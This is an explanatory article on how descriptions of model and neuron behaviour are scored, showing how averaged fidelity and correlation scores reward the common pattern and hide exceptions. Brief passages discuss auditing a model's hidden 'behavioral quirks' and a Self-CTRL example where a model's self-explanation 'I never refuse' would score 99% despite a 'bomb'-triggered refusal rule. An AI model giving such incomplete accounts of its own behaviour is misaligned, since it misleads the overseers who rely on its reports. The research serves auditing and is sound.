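# Average fidelity scores and the exceptions they hide in descriptions of model behaviour

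## What is being graded when a description of a model is scored?

Training a machine-learning model adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes out the rules the model follows, and the finished numbers can't be read like a program. To understand what a model or one part of it does, researchers therefore write a *description* of that behaviour in prose, rules or code. The model or part being described is the description's *target*. For example, "approves a loan when income is steady and debts are low" could describe a whole model, and "fires on the names of weekdays" could describe one neuron.

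The usual way to check a description is to use it to make predictions. Someone who knows only the description predicts what the target will do on a batch of test inputs. The tester then runs the target on the same inputs and uses a formula to turn the matches and mismatches into one score, nearly always some kind of average over the batch. What that score measures depends on the target, who or what makes the predictions, and the formula.

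### Targets

Researchers have been describing whole models since at least 1995, when Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described neural networks with decision trees. Their algorithm queries a trained network as often as it needs to and builds a flowchart of at most fifteen tests that sorts cases the way the network does. A simple model trained to imitate a complex one is called a *surrogate*. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, similarly condense models that pool the outputs of many decision trees into a list of if-then rules. A language model, unlike a loan model, can write the description of itself. In one set-up in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model reads a test situation and predicts its own outcome on it, such as the probability that it will take a certain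 action.

A target can also be much smaller than a model. In a language model, a *neuron* is one of the intermediate values that a layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). This value is called the neuron's activation, and the neuron fires when it is positive, according to Feldhus and Kopf's survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). Neurons are hard to describe because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a vision model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

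The remedy at the time was to describe *features* instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that is meant to stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Features are found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of values, nearly all of them zero on any given token. Features are less clearly the better unit than they seemed in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for a language model's computations as sparse-autoencoder features are.

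Whether a description is of a neuron or a feature matters less for scoring than one might expect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats both as "units", meaning any part of a network that gives a single number for each input. A description of a unit is a human-readable approximation of the function from input to number. It should convey which inputs make the number high and which do not.

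### From a description to a prediction

A description written as code is easy to score because the tester can run it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs to describe attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much each token draws on other tokens. Each program takes a text and returns a predicted attention pattern. Its score is how much that prediction overlaps with the head's real pattern on texts not used to write the program. Since a program returns the same kind of object as a head, it can also replace the head. When programs replaced a quarter of the heads, the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) rose by as little as 16% on average.

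A prose description can't be run as a program, so scoring it requires a *simulator*, a person or language model that reads the description and predicts the target's behaviour from it. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. A simulator then read each explanation alongside sample texts and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Other tests require less of the simulator. In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave a language model a description and three input–output pairs, and asked which of the pairs fitted the description.

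When a simulator is used, the score depends on both the description and the simulator reading it. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns. The description's wording can also be ambiguous. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003 themselves. They include both, write the description out as a set of strings, and read it as the claim that the neuron fires on all and only those strings, which is precise enough to be proved false.

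Descriptions can also be written in restricted languages, which fall between prose and code. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents one for describing features. In it, "the last name of a politician when it follows their title" becomes a pattern that matches any political title followed by any last name. These patterns scored about as well as prose and were far shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one of the two prose methods tested.

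### The capitals program

A toy target makes the rest easier to follow. A program takes the name of a country and returns its capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". (It is adapted from a function in the benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues built.) Take 195 countries, 12 of them in South America. Two people study the program, and each writes a description:

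- **Description A:** "Returns the capital."
- **Description B:** "Returns the capital, except in every country of the Americas south of the United States, where it returns undefined."

Anyone relying on A will expect a capital for Peru and the eleven other South American countries, and will not get one. Anyone relying on B will be right about those twelve but will also expect "undefined" for Mexico, Cuba, Jamaica and the rest of Central America and the Caribbean, where the program works normally. A therefore matches the program on more countries than B, although only a reader of B would know that the program can fail.

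### Fidelity is not accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely the behaviour predicted from a description matches the target's actual behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. For example, someone using description A predicts that the program will name Lima as the capital of Peru. Lima is the capital, but the program gives a different answer, so the prediction is wrong. A faithful description predicts the target's mistakes, and a description scores lower when it predicts the correct answer where the target gives a wrong one.

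Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy, the percentage of test cases that a tree classified correctly, and fidelity, the percentage on which the tree and the network gave the same classification. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was 84.5% accurate, and the tree describing it was 81.8% accurate and 94.1% faithful. The network was therefore wrong on 15.5% of the records, while the tree differed from it on only 5.9%, so the tree repeated the network's error on at least 9.6% of the records, as a faithful description should. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was 87.6% accurate but only 85.7% faithful, so it must have correctly classified some sequences that the network got wrong. Each of those counted against its fidelity.

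A description can fit a model's predictions much better than it fits the real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in the predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%. The 92% is a valid measure of fidelity to the network, but it would mislead someone who took it as evidence about insurance costs.

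Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which is whether the surrogate reaches its predictions in the same way as the original. One test of internal fidelity is to rank the inputs by importance in each model and compare the rankings. The scores discussed here measure external fidelity, so a description can get a perfect score and still be wrong about the mechanism.

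### Agreement, correlation, precision and recall

The simplest measure of fidelity is the *agreement rate*, the share of test inputs on which the prediction matches what the target did. Craven and Shavlik's fidelity is an agreement rate. Agreement rates suit targets that give one of a few answers, such as a classifier or the capitals program.

Activations are numbers, and a simulator will rarely predict one exactly, so testers of neuron descriptions often use *correlation*, which measures how closely the predicted activations rise and fall with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The scale of the predictions does not affect the score, so a simulator whose predictions are all exactly half the real values still gets a 1.

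*Precision* and *recall* split the errors by kind. Precision is, of the inputs on which the description predicts the behaviour, the share on which it occurs. Recall is, of the inputs on which the behaviour occurs, the share the description predicts. Suppose that a tester takes the description "years between 2000 and 2003" and runs the neuron on 100 short texts, with these invented results:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire |
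|---|---|---|
| Description predicts firing | 6 | 2 |
| Description predicts no firing | 4 | 88 |

Of the hundred texts, the description predicts firing on eight, and the neuron fires on six of those, so precision is 75%. The neuron fires on ten texts in all, so recall is 60%. The description also correctly predicts no firing on 88 texts, which brings the agreement rate to 94%. With firing coded as 1 and not firing as 0, the correlation between prediction and behaviour is 0.64.

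If "2001" appears in a text and the neuron does not fire, the description is too broad, and precision falls. If the neuron fires on "pizza", the description has left something out, and recall falls. To find the first kind of error, a tester can write new texts that fit the description and see whether the target responds. To find the second, the tester starts with texts on which the target is known to respond and checks whether the description covers them. Boggust and colleagues used both kinds of test on their features.

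Researchers have not settled on a single measure of fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists accuracy, squared error and correlation among the formulas researchers use to compare a surrogate with the original model. It also notes that some researchers compute fidelity separately for each class when the classes differ greatly in size.

### Exceptions, slices and noise

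The *majority pattern* is the behaviour that a target shows on most test inputs. The capitals program's majority pattern is to return the capital. An *exception* is a set of inputs, usually small, on which the target departs from the majority pattern, as the program does on South America. The departure is systematic, and a person can state which inputs it affects. The program returns "undefined" every time a user asks about Peru, for example. A *slice* is a subset of inputs defined by a stated property, such as a region, a class or a topic. South America is a slice of the 195 countries.

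Another program might return "undefined" at random on one query in sixteen. It would fail about as often as the capitals program (12 in 195), but its failures would be noise, because nobody could predict which queries would fail. The most a description could add is the failure rate. A better description can therefore recover marks lost to an exception, but not marks lost to noise. Schwettmann and colleagues included both noise and exceptions in their numeric test functions. They added random noise to the output of some functions, and in others they overwrote the output on one stretch of the inputs and asked the describer to report where that stretch began and ended.

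OpenAI warned that a neuron may represent a concept that people do not understand or have no words for. The neuron's behaviour would then be perfectly systematic but look like noise to anyone trying to describe it in a sentence.

Getting 12 countries out of 195 wrong matters a good deal to a travel agency that mostly sells trips to two of those 12, Brazil and Argentina. How often an exception appears in a test set depends on how the tester sampled, which may have little to do with how often users meet it or how much it harms them. Schwettmann and colleagues note that in a real model a small region of odd behaviour could stem from bias in the training data, and they connect the search for such regions with fairness and accountability. In Eshbaugh's example of house prices, a linear surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in a network's predictions across the middle of the income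 range, but only 29% for the homes with the lowest incomes, which he had left out of the training data.

Sometimes people ask for a description of a model's behaviour specifically to find the exception. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a method for identifying a "behavioral quirk" that a model has picked up, which ends in a list of the five most likely guesses. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a grader reads what a model predicts about its own behaviour and extracts the single most specific claim. If the model offers several, the grader takes the one that would most shape an auditor's hypothesis. An auditor already assumes that a chatbot answers ordinary questions helpfully. A description that said only this could predict nearly every reply in a random sample of conversations, but the auditor would learn nothing from it.

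## Why does an average reward the common pattern?

An average counts every test input equally, so a group of inputs affects it only in proportion to its size. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define fidelity as an average of this kind over the data points. The result is the same if the tester first sorts the points into two piles, one for the exceptions and one for everything else. If exceptions make up a share *p* of the test inputs, then

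average fidelity = (1 − *p*) × fidelity on the majority + *p* × fidelity on the exceptions

If exceptions make up a fraction *p* of the test inputs, a description that is right on all the other inputs and wrong on every exception scores 1 − *p*, so leaving out the exceptions lowers the score by at most *p*. When exceptions are 1% of the inputs, a describer who finds them, works out what they have in common and states it correctly gains at most one percentage point. An error that affects 1% of the majority inputs lowers the score by about as much.

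An agreement rate also doesn't measure how serious a mismatch is. If the capitals program deleted the user's files when asked about Peru, description A ("Returns the capital") would lose one mark in 195, the same as it loses now for "undefined".

### When a rough warning loses to silence

Description B's warning covers all of the Americas south of the United States, so it is wrong about 21 countries outside South America.

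| | A is right on | B is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (183 countries) | 183 | 162 |
| South America (12 countries) | 0 | 12 |
| All 195 countries | 183 (93.8%) | 174 (89.2%) |

The description with no warning wins by 4.6 points.

Adding a warning to a description changes the predictions only for the inputs the warning covers. It corrects the predictions for real exceptions and makes the other predictions wrong. The warning therefore raises the agreement rate only if its precision, the share of the inputs it covers that are exceptions, is above 50%. B's warning covers 33 countries and is right about 12 of them, a precision of 36%, so it lowers the agreement rate. A warning with that precision lowers the rate whether the exception covers 6% of inputs or 0.06%, and *p* only limits how much the rate can change.

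This assumes the warning describes what the target does instead. "May behave oddly in Latin America" gives a simulator no specific behaviour to predict, so it is unlikely to raise the score even on the twelve countries where it is true.

The same arithmetic applies to tornado forecasts. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began forecasting twice a day whether there would be a tornado in each of eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a forecast-verification page from an Australian weather-research centre, gives the full counts. Of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were right, but a critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. To beat that score, Finley's tornado forecasts needed to be right more than half the time, and only 28 of 100 were. They were still informative, because a tornado was about 33 times as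 likely where he had forecast one (28 in 100) as where he hadn't (23 in 2,703).

### The same effect in a correlation

Agreement rates are a poor way to score descriptions of neurons because most neurons are inactive most of the time. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, the description "never fires" is correct for 99.9% of tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues criticize accuracy for the same reason, since it depends mostly on inputs where the neuron is inactive and the described concept is absent.

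Correlation gives no credit to a description like "never fires", because a prediction that never changes can't rise and fall with the real activations. Finley's forecasts, which were less accurate than always predicting "no tornado", have a correlation of 0.38 with the actual tornadoes. But correlation penalises a description much less when it covers most of the behaviour and leaves out a part.

To see why, take a neuron that either fires or doesn't, and sort the test inputs into four groups. Hits are inputs where the description predicts firing and the neuron fires. False alarms are inputs where only the description says so, misses are inputs where only the neuron fires, and correct silences are the rest. For yes/no data, the Pearson correlation is

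(hits × correct silences − false alarms × misses) / √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct silences + false alarms) × (correct silences + misses)]

Now divide the top and bottom by the number of correct silences. When the behaviour is rare, that number is huge. On the top, the product of false alarms and misses shrinks to almost nothing and leaves the hits. Under the root, the last two brackets each shrink to about 1. What remains is

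hits / √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses)] = √(precision × recall)

Crall (2023) gives the full proof in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, and added a computer-checked version in 2026. Ecologists had noticed the result earlier. They wanted a measure of how often two meadow flowers grow together that wouldn't change if the survey also covered swamps where neither grows.

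The approximation is already close at moderate sizes. For Finley's forecasts, it gives 0.39 against a true value of 0.38. For the neuron in the previous section, which fires on ten of the 100 texts tested, it gives 0.67 against 0.64.

A description with perfect precision that misses 5% of the cases has a correlation of about √0.95, or 0.975, which is only 0.025 below a perfect score. Missing 20% of the cases lowers the correlation to 0.89, and missing half still leaves it at 0.71.

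A rough warning about exceptions also has to meet nearly the same standard as before. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a very large sample, of which 950 are weekday names and 50 are names of public holidays. The description "weekday names" covers the 950 with no false alarms and scores 0.975. A second clause that catches all 50 holidays raises the score only if it adds no more than 52 false alarms, so it has to be right about half the time.

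Overly broad descriptions can also score well. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that says just "stop" has perfect recall and low precision, but EleutherAI warns that its correlation can still be high. By the formula above, the score depends on how often "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" in the sample. The description scores 0.95 if nine in ten uses do, and 0.32 if only one in ten does. Testers who choose texts because the feature fires strongly on them will get a sample closer to the first case.

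### Weak activations barely count

Real activations vary in strength, which can make an omission lower the score even less. For each input, the Pearson formula multiplies the real activation's distance from its mean by the predicted activation's distance from its own mean, then adds up the products. For a neuron that is mostly silent, both means are close to zero, so a correctly predicted input with a tenth of another input's activation adds only about a hundredth as much to the sum.

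If a description predicts some of a neuron's firings exactly, misses the others and raises no false alarms, the correlation between its predictions and the neuron's activations is close to the square root of the share of total squared activation that comes from the firings it predicts. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on 50 weekday names, 1 on 50 month names, and 0 on the other 9,900 tokens in a sample. The description "weekday names" misses half of the firings, yet its correlation is 0.995. If the tester recorded only whether the neuron fired, every firing would count equally and the same description would score 0.71.

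One argument for weighting by strength is that a neuron's effect on the next layer grows with its activation. But weak activations can also matter. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that some of the model behaviours they wanted to understand depended on activations below a neuron's top range.

Squared error has a similar bias towards large values. Schwettmann and colleagues count a description of a numeric function as successful if its average squared error is less than a tenth of the function's average squared value, over inputs from −128 to 128. When they overwrite a bounded stretch of a function, it is 5 to 20 units long, or 2% to 8% of that range. For example, a function might return its input unchanged, except between 50 and 60, where it returns roughly zero. The description "returns its input" misses the exception but has an error of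 0.022 by this measure, well under the limit of 0.1. If the same ten-unit stretch lay between −5 and 5, where the input values are small, the error would be about 0.00006.

### Choosing the top scorer

So far the score has only graded descriptions that already exist. It has more influence when it decides which descriptions anyone gets to read.

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. For each neuron, a describer model read ten to twenty of the texts that activated it most strongly and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator then scored each candidate by correlation on 25 other excerpts, 20 of them strongly activating and five random, and the highest-scoring description went into the database. The team had earlier sampled 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons and trained the describer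 to produce descriptions like the best one for each neuron.

This kind of selection works well when the candidates differ a lot. For one neuron, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. On 100 neurons, the selected descriptions averaged 0.61, while a human expert who could also revise descriptions to raise the score averaged 0.55.

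A clause about an exception makes a much smaller difference to the score. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, covering a missing 5% of cases adds about 0.025. When Choi and colleagues rescored the winning descriptions on a new set of excerpts, the scores differed by 0.04 on average. The comparison is rough, because all the candidates for a neuron are scored on the same excerpts and because a winner's score tends to drop on retesting. Still, chance variation in the excerpts could hide a gain of 0.025, and a clause that is wrong more often than right will usually lower the score. A candidate that neatly describes only the majority pattern will therefore often score highest. A describer trained on such winners gets few examples of clauses about exceptions and learns to write few of them.

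That is an inference from the arithmetic. Choi and colleagues did not test it. They acknowledge that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's full behaviour, because they scored the descriptions mostly on the strongest activations. After trying the descriptions out, they also called for a score based on precision.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) later proposed training models in a similar way to explain their own behaviour, scoring each explanation by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict what the model does on related inputs. One of its examples is a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". An accurate statement of that rule would help anyone monitoring the model see where it will refuse too much or too little. How much training rewards that accuracy depends on how many of the related prompts contain the word. If one in a hundred did, and the score were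 a plain agreement rate, "I never refuse" would get 99%.

A preference for short descriptions also favours the common pattern, and this can be proved for rule lists. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that finds the best list of if-then rules for predicting recorded outcomes. Given a model's predictions instead of the outcomes, it would produce a surrogate for that model. The algorithm minimises the share of cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule improves the score only if it reduces the share of wrong cases by more than one percentage point.

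Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must cover at least a share λ of the data. If a rule covers less, deleting it can add errors only on the cases it covered, so the error rises by less than λ while the penalty falls by λ. The shorter list scores better, so the original was not optimal. With λ at 0.01, a rule about South America could survive, since it covers 6.2% of countries. If the program failed only on Peru, which is 0.5% of countries, no optimal list would include a rule for it, even a perfectly accurate one. A describer told to write one short sentence faces the same trade-off, but without an exact threshold.

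### When the average is the right score

Suppose that people ask the capitals program about all 195 countries equally often, and that every wrong expectation is equally bad for them. Over one query per country, someone relying on A is wrong 12 times and someone relying on B is wrong 21 times. A is the better description for these people, and the average correctly ranks it first. An average also penalises predicting exceptions where there are none. "Always returns undefined" catches every exception but scores 6.2%.

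*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes this defence precise for classifiers that answer yes or no. It assigns a penalty of *c* to a false alarm and 1 − *c* to a miss, and calls a classifier's average penalty per case its expected regret. When *c* is one half, the two errors count equally and accuracy equals 1 − 2 × expected regret, so ranking classifiers by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by expected regret.

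They argue that accuracy is meaningful only if both kinds of error are equally bad, "yes" cases are as common in use as in testing, and people agree on the trade-off. They think these conditions are rarely met. In criminal sentencing, for example, maximising accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise calls equal weighting of errors a "strong assumption" built into accuracy. Even so, accuracy remains popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML and FAccT, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes/no classifiers used accuracy.

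How precise a warning has to be depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. A warning is worth adding when its hits, multiplied by the harm of a miss, exceed its false alarms, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. Its precision therefore has to be above a threshold, which Flores and colleagues call *c*, and which is 50% only when the two harms are equal. Finley's forecasts were better than "no tornado" for anyone who would lose more than 2.6 times as much from an unexpected tornado as from a false alarm, and B is better than A when a missed failure does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a needless warning.

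If the test inputs don't match how people use the target, *p* should change. The travel agency that mostly sells trips to Brazil and Argentina should replace 6.2% with the share of its own queries about South America. That share is above one half, so A is wrong more often than right on the agency's queries.

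## How are explanations of neurons scored, and what do the test samples leave out?

A correlation or agreement rate reflects mistakes only on the texts in the test. A language model can read an unlimited variety of text, but testers usually check a description of a neuron or feature on roughly ten to two hundred short passages. The choice of passages determines which exceptions can affect the score. Many testers still use or adapt a procedure that OpenAI published on 9 May 2023. Researchers in this area usually call a description an "explanation", and the two words mean the same thing here.

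### OpenAI's procedure

The version of GPT-2 that Bills and colleagues studied was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, outline the main steps:

1. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and recorded how strongly each neuron fired.
2. GPT-4 read examples from the 20 texts that activated a neuron most strongly, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. Giving it random texts had worked less well.
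3. GPT-4 also acted as the simulator, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of the test texts on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with the tokens from all the test texts pooled together.

Bills and colleagues could also test an explanation more directly, by replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measuring how much the model's output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation after finding that it was a reasonable substitute.

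OpenAI found that over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed the scores for a sample of 400 neurons and got an average of 0.16.

OpenAI treated a score of 0.8 as a sign that, in GPT-4's assessment, an explanation captures most of what a neuron does when it fires at its strongest. That claim leaves out weaker activations and allows exceptions even among the strongest ones. For a neuron that either fires or doesn't, a correlation of 0.8 means that precision times recall is about 0.64. An explanation with no false alarms could therefore miss about 36% of the firings in the test and still score 0.8.

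OpenAI also warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because they describe a correlation without the mechanism that produces it. When Huang and colleagues audited the explanations, even the most confident ones had high error rates.

### Top-and-random sampling

A neuron that fires on one token in ten thousand will probably not fire at all in a handful of random texts, which leaves nothing to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore also tested explanations with *top-and-random sampling*, which mixes texts that activate the neuron strongly with texts picked at random. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call this the standard in the literature. They say it gives a steadier score from few texts but introduces some bias.

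Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, so no short explanation could predict their activity well on random text. Adding the strongest texts shows how well the method might work if researchers had already solved that problem.

This sampling works poorly when an explanation is too broad. Leo Gao of the OpenAI team discovered the real neuron behind the "stop" example in the previous section. It fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later described the case.

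For example, suppose that "stop" is one token in 10,000, and that the test has five strongly activating texts, each with one "don't stop" or "can't stop", and five random texts of 64 tokens each. The random texts contain 320 tokens, so the chance that "stop" appears in them is about 3%. In the other 97% of tests, the broad explanation and the correct one give the same predictions and both get a perfect score. If "stop" appears once in the random texts, the broad explanation has five hits and one false alarm, which still gives a correlation of 0.91. On a large sample where only one "stop" in ten activates the neuron, the broad explanation would score 0.32, as calculated earlier.

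Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. A narrower feature is easier to describe too broadly, and random text is less likely to contain the cases that would reveal the error.

Top-and-random sampling is also poor at detecting behaviour that an explanation leaves out. If a neuron fires strongly on weekday names and weakly on month names, the texts that activate it most will all be about weekdays. GPT-4 writes the explanation from texts like these, and half the test consists of more of them. The weaker behaviour can appear only in the random texts, where the correlation formula gives it very little weight.

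In 2023, OpenAI partly addressed this by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revise the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. This raised the scores. Measuring precision properly is harder because the simulator has to be run on enough ordinary text to find the false alarms, which Gao and colleagues found too expensive with GPT-4.

They instead described each feature with a set of short word patterns with wildcards. Their program takes a text that activates the feature and cuts words from the front until it finds the shortest ending that still activates it. It then replaces each remaining position with a blank to see which words matter. A computer can search for these patterns without a simulator, which makes it practical to measure precision, but the patterns can express much less than English can. One feature's patterns had a precision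 of 97% and a recall of 56%, so nearly all the errors were omissions. Those two figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.74, but a reader given only the correlation could not tell which kind of error was more common.

### Four tests from EleutherAI

In July 2024, EleutherAI tried four other ways to score explanations of features. Each replaces the predicted activation level with a yes-or-no question about whether the feature fires.

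| Test | What the language model does | Texts for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the feature | 50 activating, 20 random non-activating |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | 70 activating, 20 of them with the wrong tokens marked |
| Generation | Writes texts that should activate the feature | 10 new texts |
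| Neighbours | Tells the feature's texts apart from those of a similar feature | Texts that activate the similar feature serve as counterexamples |

**Detection** is good at exposing omissions because it tests weak activations as often as strong ones. EleutherAI ranks the activating texts by how strongly they activate the feature, divides the ranking into ten equal groups, and draws five texts from each. In the previous section, the description "weekday names" had a correlation of 0.995 for a neuron that also fired weakly on just as many month names. In a detection test, half of the activating texts would contain month names, and the description would miss them all.

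Detection scores need a correction because the test contains more activating texts than non-activating ones. The explanation "fires on everything" would be right on 50 of the 70 texts, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating texts that it rejects. "Fires on everything" then gets 50%, and "weekday names" gets about 75%. But each share is still an average over many texts, so if an exception makes up 5% of the activating texts, leaving it out of the explanation lowers the balanced accuracy by only 2.5 points.

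An explanation that is too broad can still get a perfect score. Twenty random texts will rarely include the word "stop", so the explanation "the word stop" will usually score as well as the correct one. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. Detection also doesn't check which token activates the feature, so an explanation that identifies the right kind of text but the wrong word can pass.

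**Fuzzing** covers that last gap. If an explanation names the wrong word, the scorer should reject the correctly marked texts. But as Paulo and colleagues point out, fuzzing is lenient towards explanations that name the right word and omit its context. In a text that contains "don't stop", the marked token is "stop", which matches the explanation "the word stop". When the marks are on some other word, the scorer correctly rejects them. The test could expose the missing context only if the text contained a second "stop" and the marks fell on that one.

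When EleutherAI looked through individual features, it found that the scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked texts, even though the wrong marks were on random words.

**Generation** is much better at catching explanations that are too broad. A model given only the explanation "the word stop" may well write about bus stops, which won't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two real examples. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of features, described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that explanation didn't activate it at all. The feature responded to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature had been explained as "third-person singular verbs", but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

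A failed generation test doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong, since the model may have written texts that don't fit it. The test also can't detect omissions. If the explanation is "stop after don't" but the feature also activates on "can't stop", every text written from the explanation will activate the feature, and "can't stop" will never come up. Generation may also miss a small exception inside the behaviour that an explanation describes, because a model asked for ten examples will tend to write typical ones.

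The **neighbour** test deliberately uses near misses as counterexamples, taken from texts that activate similar features. Large autoencoders often split one broad concept across several narrow features, which tend to have similar directions in the network's activations. If one feature fires on "don't stop" and a similar one fires on "bus stop", texts that activate the second make good counterexamples for the first. An explanation that described the first feature as "the word stop" would wrongly match all of them.

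This works only where the autoencoder has a suitable neighbouring feature. Similar features can also fire on the same text, which then isn't a counterexample. EleutherAI had not dealt with this overlap thoroughly, and put its results for neighbours in an appendix.

These tests became popular partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. A tester can use the savings to include more texts and weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues also recommend using more than one test, because each fails in a different way.

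### Explanations written from the strongest examples

Sampling across deciles also let Paulo and colleagues check how OpenAI's way of writing explanations affects their quality. For each of more than 500 features, they had a language model write explanations from different selections of activating texts, some containing only the texts that activated the feature most strongly and others drawn from the whole range. They then scored every explanation on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

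The explanations written from the strongest texts were more concise and better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature. But they matched fewer of the activating texts, and the weaker the activation, the worse they did. Explanations written from the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. Paulo and colleagues note that scoring the explanations only on the strongest texts, as was common, would have hidden this difference.

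It isn't clear how much weak activity an explanation should cover. EleutherAI observed that a feature's weak activations tend to be less related to the concept it seems to represent, especially in smaller autoencoders. Some of them may be noise, and trying to include them can make an explanation vague. Paulo and colleagues found that drawing examples evenly across the activation deciles sometimes produced explanations too broad to be meaningful.

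This makes it harder to use the scores to choose a method. Showing the describer more varied examples reduces omissions, which detection measures well. But it can also make explanations broader, and random counterexamples are a poor test of that, so part of the improvement in the score could come from errors that the test is unlikely to catch. Paulo and colleagues say in their conclusion that the choice of non-activating texts still needs work.

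### Current practice

OpenAI's correlation score was still widely used in 2025 and 2026. Feldhus and Kopf found in their October 2025 survey that simulation was the most common automated way to evaluate descriptions, and they listed ten studies that used the correlation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two dominant systems, OpenAI's simulation and Delphi, the software library that grew out of EleutherAI's tests.

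Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use the correlation both to grade explanations and to improve them. Because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, their system writes a separate explanation for each, about five per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. It then rewrites each explanation up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one with the highest score. Separate explanations should help with a common omission, where a single sentence covers one of a neuron's strong patterns and leaves out the others. But the system uses only texts that activate the neuron strongly, so it is unlikely to find weak behaviour.

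*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders and includes a version of detection. It tests each feature on only 14 texts: the two that activate the feature most strongly, two from a draw that favours strong activations, and ten random ones. The score is plain accuracy, so if none of the random texts activates the feature, predicting that it never fires scores 71%. This test is worse than EleutherAI's original at exposing omissions, because only four texts are chosen for activating the feature, and most of those activate it strongly. It has no near misses either.

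Neuronpedia publishes fuzzing scores for its explanations. According to its settings page, the test draws ten texts from each of ten activation levels, plus 100 non-activating texts with random tokens marked, and reports balanced accuracy. The stored tests that Chen examined for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model used only 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. Even if each random passage had a 1% chance of containing a near miss, about 95% of tests with five such passages would have none.

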